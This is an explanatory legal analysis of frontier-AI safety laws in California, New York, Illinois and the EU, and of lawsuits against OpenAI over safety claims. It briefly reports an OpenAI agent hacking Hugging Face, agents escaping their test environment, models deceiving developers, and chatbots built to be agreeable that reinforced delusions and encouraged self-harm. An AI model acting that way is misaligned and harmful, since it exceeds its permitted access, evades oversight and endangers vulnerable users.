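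The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements by a developer about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a developer that claimed its model couldn't help anyone make a nerve agent could hardly rely on this exemption if its own tests had found such help in 12 of 100 attempts, but it probably could if it had tested carefully and missed the problem.

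The ban is weaker against slogans. When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most aligned model, it didn't mention any of the harms in California's definition, so it is doubtful that the claim was a statement about catastrophic risk, though general laws against deception may still apply. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to keep its claims vague. SB 53 makes vagueness less useful by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the results, with every new frontier model.

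Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be penalized. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with revenue of $400 million, also has to report incidents and tell the truth, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's version of the amending bill, defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier model" in the same words as California's law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions with trivial changes. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common regulatory model for the states. Developers can use one set of definitions in all three states, but any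 mistake in those definitions is repeated in all three laws.

The duties differ more than the definitions:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief |
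| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York also requires a large developer to describe "in detail" in its framework how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. If a developer wrote only that it takes biological risks seriously and consults experts, New York would have a stronger case against it than California would. New York's new AI office can write rules to carry out the law and may consider further reporting requirements, but the law does not expressly allow it to change the definitions.

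The New York and California laws also differ slightly in scope. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has neither limit.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest seen at TRUSTe, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

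### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union's market, either because of the model's reach or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a regulator could argue that widespread discrimination by a model is a systemic risk, although it would not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

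The AI Act is more exact about which models it covers. It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, without a new act of Parliament.

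The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay".

Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code replaces that phrase with deadlines. Signatories must first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including the copying of model weights) within five, a death within 10, and most other harms within 15. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code makes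 "systemic risk" more specific but doesn't change the broader legal definition.

In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they mainly bought time. Her criticism concerns the requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models.

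### One stolen model under four laws

Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Nobody has been hurt at that point. On 20 March the thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The developer learns of the attack and the death the same day. The model is in use in New York, Illinois and Europe, and the developer has signed the European code.

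| Law | Report of the theft | Report of the death |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | By 4 April |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | By 23 March |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not required | By 23 March |
| EU AI Act, following the code | By 6 March | By 30 March |

The states don't require a report of the theft because it hasn't yet injured anyone. But a warning would be most useful in the first three weeks, when police could look for the thieves and hospitals could prepare for an attack. In Europe, the Commission would know within five days.

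After the death, the Illinois and New York deadlines come first. If the hospital's computers are still down and other patients are in danger, all three states give the developer only until 21 March to tell a suitable authority. If the shutdown counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the European deadline would be earlier, on 22 March.

The developer could still dispute some of these dates. It might argue that the patient's death resulted from the thieves' attack and not from the copying of the weights. In California, it might say that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigators linked the attack to its model. Illinois leaves less room for delay, because its deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident occurred. Under these definitions, the disputes are about cause or timing,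 and a judge can decide them without settling what "safety" means.

### How the definitions changed in drafting

New York's original RAISE Act would probably have required a report of the theft by 4 March. According to National Law Review, the Act's "safety incidents" included the theft, escape or inadvertent release of model weights, critical failures of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. An incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but it counted even if nobody had been hurt.

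New York lawmakers passed that version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed changes to scale the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. She signed the original bill in December, and lawmakers agreed to adopt her changes the next year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The amendment reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

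The order of events suggests that lobbying weakened the law as a whole. It is less clear that anyone lobbied for the injury condition, which came with the text borrowed from California. The amendment also removed the cost condition that had limited the law's coverage. The original Act generally applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million.

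Legislators broadened California's definition of catastrophic risk while drafting SB 53. The threshold fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in an early version to more than 50 by September 2025, according to two analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless it was amended, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

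Dropping independent audits weakened SB 53 more than lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk strengthened it. The early version would have required these audits from 2030. The law was also a retreat from the vetoed SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it that bill's "weaker sequel". Someone who read only the definition of catastrophic risk could think that California had made SB 53 stronger.

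### Thresholds that developers choose

The states define "catastrophic risk", but each large developer decides which test results show that a model might pose one. The developer's framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities and how the developer applies protections. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

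A developer must then follow its own framework or face a penalty, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the developer with the clearest promise takes the greatest legal risk. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that gives useful help with nerve agents in more than 5 of 100 attempts, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards if tests show "significant" risk. If both release models that give such help in 12 of 100 attempts, the first company has broken the law, but the attorney general would find it much harder to prove that the second has.

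The first company could also change its framework before the release. It would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. Outsiders would therefore find out, but the states don't require the justification to be good. Anthropic already published the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily, so the new duty will matter more for a company that would rather change its promises quietly.

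An auditor in Illinois would check whether the developer had substantially complied with these duties, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company follows its procedures. The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and can recommend improvements. But if the developer has set a high threshold for danger and kept to it, the law gives the auditor no lower threshold to apply.

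The European code also lets developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they have to justify these levels to the Commission, which can investigate the model and demand changes. This is closer to what Starr wanted for nuclear power, although the developer still makes the first proposal.

Legislators have good reasons to leave some of this to developers. Tests go out of date, and a threshold written into a statute in 2025 might cover the wrong weapons or be too easy by 2027. Published frameworks also let legislators compare approaches before they choose a common standard. Until they choose one, two companies can comply with the law while using "could pose a catastrophic risk" for very different levels of danger.

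### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is therefore €300 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million regardless of the company's size.

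The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These steps show that the Commission is using its powers, but a request for information doesn't test what "systemic risk" or "serious incident" means, whereas a disputed fine might.

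Stan also reports that in July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could easily call this a safety incident in everyday language. Under California's definition, if nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, the developer would have to report the hack only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would make that judgement first, and if it decided not to report the hack, it would have no reason to announce that decision.

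The public can learn little about how California's definitions are working. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first official summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law.

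SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" somewhat more broadly for whistleblower protection than for incident reporting. Its whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, which here include a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. An employee who guards a model's weights could therefore qualify for protection because of thefts that the company would not have to report. The whistleblower provisions also cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model, regardless of its training compute.

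### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the most exact number in the state laws, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer operations than that, and many with considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the computing power behind its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

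The states count reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a figure for the original run alone could be too low. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread, notes Anthropic's clarification that its statement includes the later training (backslashN, 2026). A model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ in later training has a total of 9 × 10²⁵, so it isn't a frontier model under any of the three laws. If the developer then improved it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become one.

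If the stolen model in the earlier example had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, no state would have required the developer to report even the patient's death. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but don't require it. The developer wouldn't have had to publish a risk assessment for the model, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't have covered it. The European deadlines would have stayed the same, because 9 × 10²⁵ is still well above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

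The state laws could still apply to Anthropic, because its statement concerned only "most" models. A reader who replied to backslashN thought that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a framework for the models above the threshold. But customers would be wrong to assume that the framework's legal protections cover every Claude model, and they have no easy way to find out which ones it covers.

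The same reader guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then could produce an equally capable model with a third as many, or 10²⁶. The laws apply only above 10²⁶, so they would not cover that second model. If developers made a similar gain every year, a model as capable as Fable 5 would also fall below the European threshold in a little over three years. These figures are guesses, but Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The American export controls of the 1990s had the opposite problem, because their threshold came to cover ordinary computers that officials had not meant to control.

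California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. They do not seem to have expected a leading company to advance the frontier with models below the threshold. Only the legislature can change the definition, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic's statement, and every year after that.

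The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two, since a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. But outsiders may be unable to verify it, even when the threshold is exact. If McCandlish is right, they had been overestimating the training compute of Anthropic's models and learned of the error only because the company told them.

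One alternative to compute is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A law that replaced compute with loss could therefore still miss some models that become dangerous through reinforcement learning.

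Lawmakers could also keep 10²⁶ as the threshold for being a frontier developer, but apply the duties to every general-purpose model that such a developer releases. California's whistleblower rules already work this way. A company that had trained at least one model above the threshold would then be covered for its smaller models too, but a new competitor that had never needed that much computing power would still not be covered.

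## Lawsuits over claims that a product is safe

SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models. When a company tells ordinary customers that its chatbot or car is safe, American courts apply older, broader laws against deceiving consumers and investors. These laws don't define "safe", so judges must decide what a reasonable person would take it to mean.

### What makes a claim deceptive

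The FTC set out the usual American test for deception in 1983. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The company need not have meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, since most people care whether a product will hurt them. So a company accused over the word "safe" may do better to argue that the word is puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. For example, a café can advertise the best coffee in the world because nobody takes that as a fact, but a claim that its coffee has no caffeine isn't puffery, since a laboratory can test it.

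In securities law, a statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information about the company. Judges often dismiss puffery as immaterial, reasoning that no sensible investor buys shares because of a slogan. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

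Two rulings on the same scandal show which safety claims judges will let investors sue over. In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, after treads had separated and vehicles had rolled over. Investors sued both Ford and Firestone's parent company, Bridgestone, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided both cases. In 2004 it rejected the claim against Ford, ruling that the company's praise of its own commitment to quality and safety was puffery.

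A year later the court dismissed much of the case against Bridgestone for the same reason, calling general praise of the tyres "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". But it let one claim go ahead. While regulators were investigating the tyres, the company had said that "objective data" reinforced its belief that they were safe. The investors alleged that the company's own data contradicted this, and a jury could compare the statement with the data. If the company had expressed its confidence without mentioning data, it might have won outright.

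### False claims about using AI

The first American cases about AI claims were easier because they concerned plain facts. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had said it fed its clients' data into AI to choose investments, but according to the SEC it had no such system.

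The FTC announced five AI cases that September. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when it had scored 53 per cent in independent testing.

Of these cases, the one closest to a dispute over safety involved Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons, and that one scanner had missed a knife later used to stab a student. The November 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Even in this case, the FTC could point to a specific weapon that the scanner was supposed to detect and didn't.

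### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's case was harder because it concerned two product names that contained no figures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought the case in 2022. Tesla's systems could steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver had to keep watching the road.

After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. A reasonable buyer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, which was untrue. Tesla had told buyers elsewhere that they must supervise the car, but the DMV argued that this contradicted the name and didn't correct the false impression. The judge said "Autopilot" followed a tradition of using ambiguity to mislead buyers while keeping some deniability.

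The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the DMV didn't suspend its sales.

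An ambiguous name can therefore be deceptive if it implies something people can check, such as whether the driver may stop paying attention. Although the DMV controlled a licence that Tesla needed, Tesla used the disputed names for more than three years after the DMV brought its case.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Under that law, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. According to News From The States, the complaint opens with a line from OpenAI's page on parental controls, "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so."

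The table sets out the three main statements about safety that Florida quotes, with some of its evidence against each.

| OpenAI's statement | Florida's evidence | Could a court check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | The head of an alignment team told the board that alignment and safety came third, after revenue and capabilities | Hardly, because it describes the company's priorities |
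| Parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Parents get no warnings unless they have linked their account to the child's | Partly: an intention is hard to disprove, but a court can find out when the controls send a warning |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version doesn't check ages, and researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury | Largely, because "by default" describes how an account works before anyone changes the settings |

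OpenAI's statement about its mission comes from a web page that defines safety as enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones. By that definition, a company that reduced any harm at all could say it was practising safety. The page still described safety as core to the mission after OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission on its tax return.

The claim about teenagers is the most promising for Florida, although the word "helps" weakens it. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version has no age verification or other gatekeeping "whatsoever". Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had a tool to predict users' ages and gave a more protective version to anyone whose age was uncertain. A court could settle much of this dispute by examining how the tool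 worked and what new accounts received at the time of the claim.

Some of Florida's other evidence is less direct. Several of the studies it cites are about AI chatbots in general, so their figures may not apply to ChatGPT. The complaint also describes suicides and killings that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, including the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. Much of the information about these cases comes from private lawsuits and press reports, and OpenAI can contest both the facts and whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. But if the quoted conversations are genuine, they are strong evidence that the safeguards failed some teenagers badly.

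Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. It alleges that OpenAI cut testing of GPT-4o from months to one week to launch a day before a rival Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. These allegations about OpenAI's conduct are serious, but they are weaker as evidence of deception because the complaint quotes no advertisement that promised customers a particular amount of testing.

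The most exact promise in Florida's complaint is OpenAI's pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to research on controlling much more capable AI. Florida alleges that the research team received 1 or 2 per cent, which anyone with the company's records could check. But the pledge plays only a small part in the case. Florida doesn't include it in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because it would be hard to show that it was material to consumers. Someone who wants help with a tax form is unlikely to choose a chatbot by the share of computing power its maker devotes to research, though a researcher deciding whether to work at the company might care a great deal.

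In a separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida says that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances, but it doesn't name a parent who read one and then let a child use ChatGPT. The deceptive practices claim is easier to prove on this point, because its test is whether a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

Florida also cites a 2023 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI could answer that it had published the warning. That defence would be stronger if the advertisements had carried the same warning, since ordinary users generally don't read technical reports.

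On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the company has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists both the lawsuit and the motion as under deliberation.

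### The other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). According to an opinion article, *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

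*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa, in its petition, accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users or restrict what minors could do, and cites suits by bereaved parents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said the attorneys general refused to accept that. In the safety engineers' terms, she and Altman disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

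OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. "Industry-leading" is close to puffery, since OpenAI didn't say which protections it had compared. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports more specific answers from OpenAI: users under 18 need a parent's permission, the teenage version limits content about self-harm and violence, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average shows little about the teenagers at most risk. If 95 teenagers use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and 5 use it for three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

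In August OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The launch may help the company argue that a court needn't order changes, but it doesn't show that earlier statements were true when OpenAI made them.

The states want more than corrected advertisements. Iowa is asking for up to $40,000 per violation, the deletion of user data, and a halt to further testing of advanced models until an independent body has verified their safety (정, 2026, *美 8개 주, 오픈AI에 소송⋯"챗GPT 안전성 과장"*). Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a similar pause (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

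Some of the demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate their alignment with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this would have to specify whose values count and what evidence is enough, or OpenAI wouldn't know how to comply. Researchers haven't agreed on either point. The remedy would therefore depend on "alignment", which is undefined, as is the "safety" that the states accuse OpenAI of misusing.

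Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued the company in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Four nonprofit groups also sued five developers, including Anthropic and Google, under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July, rather than with what companies said about their AI systems.

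These cases may end without a ruling on what "safe" means. In August, Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every state over social media by paying $18 billion and adding safety measures for children. A similar settlement with OpenAI could protect teenagers and still leave other companies unsure whether "helps keep teens safe by default" was a factual claim or puffery.

### Statements to investors

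Florida sued OpenAI while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation analysts thought could reach $1 trillion. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that OpenAI would have to disclose the case to investors as a risk.

The rules for such an offering are stricter than those for ordinary publicity. People who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the company and its risks, misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A false account of how the company tests its models probably wouldn't count as puffery, though a boast that safety is a core value still might.

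Writing "we believe" in front of a claim only partly protects a company. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our models are safe" could mislead investors if the company had skipped its usual tests.

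Investor documents could also help consumers' lawyers. A company has good reason to describe its risks at length to investors but leave them out of its advertisements. If it warned investors that its chatbot might encourage self-harm while telling parents that the chatbot was safe for teenagers, a state could cite the warning as evidence that the company misled parents.

### Would a careful lawyer advise vagueness?

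Suppose a developer's safety team wants to announce that its chatbot gave harmful advice in only 2 of 1,000 test conversations with simulated teenagers. The company's lawyer suggests saying "we care deeply about young people's wellbeing" instead. If the true number is 40, publishing the statistic could cost the company a great deal, while a court would probably dismiss the lawyer's version as puffery.

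The possible penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known better. If 100,000 Floridians saw the false figure, counting the advertisement as one violation would make the maximum $10,000, while counting each person would make it $1 billion. A lawyer who can't predict how the judge will count will prefer wording that creates no violation. Like the firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model, the company may then say less than it knows.

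The lawyer's advice has limits. Tesla lost over two names that contained no figures, because buyers could draw a specific but false conclusion from them. "Safe for teens" is vaguer than "98 per cent accurate", but a parent could reasonably take it to mean at least that the chatbot won't encourage a child to commit suicide. Judges also read phrases in context, so a slogan beside a list of safeguards may count as a claim about those safeguards.

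Vague wording also doesn't protect a company from claims that don't depend on advertising. Five of Florida's ten counts could go ahead even if OpenAI had never called ChatGPT safe. They cover children's data, negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Staying silent about a known danger makes a failure-to-warn claim easier to bring.

The lawyer could instead keep the figure and narrow the sentence to "In March, this version gave harmful advice in 2 of 1,000 test conversations", with a link to the method. A later update wouldn't make that statement false, and the test records would be a strong defence in a lawsuit. The sentence would still mislead parents if the company had run five tests and published only the best. The marketing department may also dislike disclosing two failures while a competitor just calls its product "safe".
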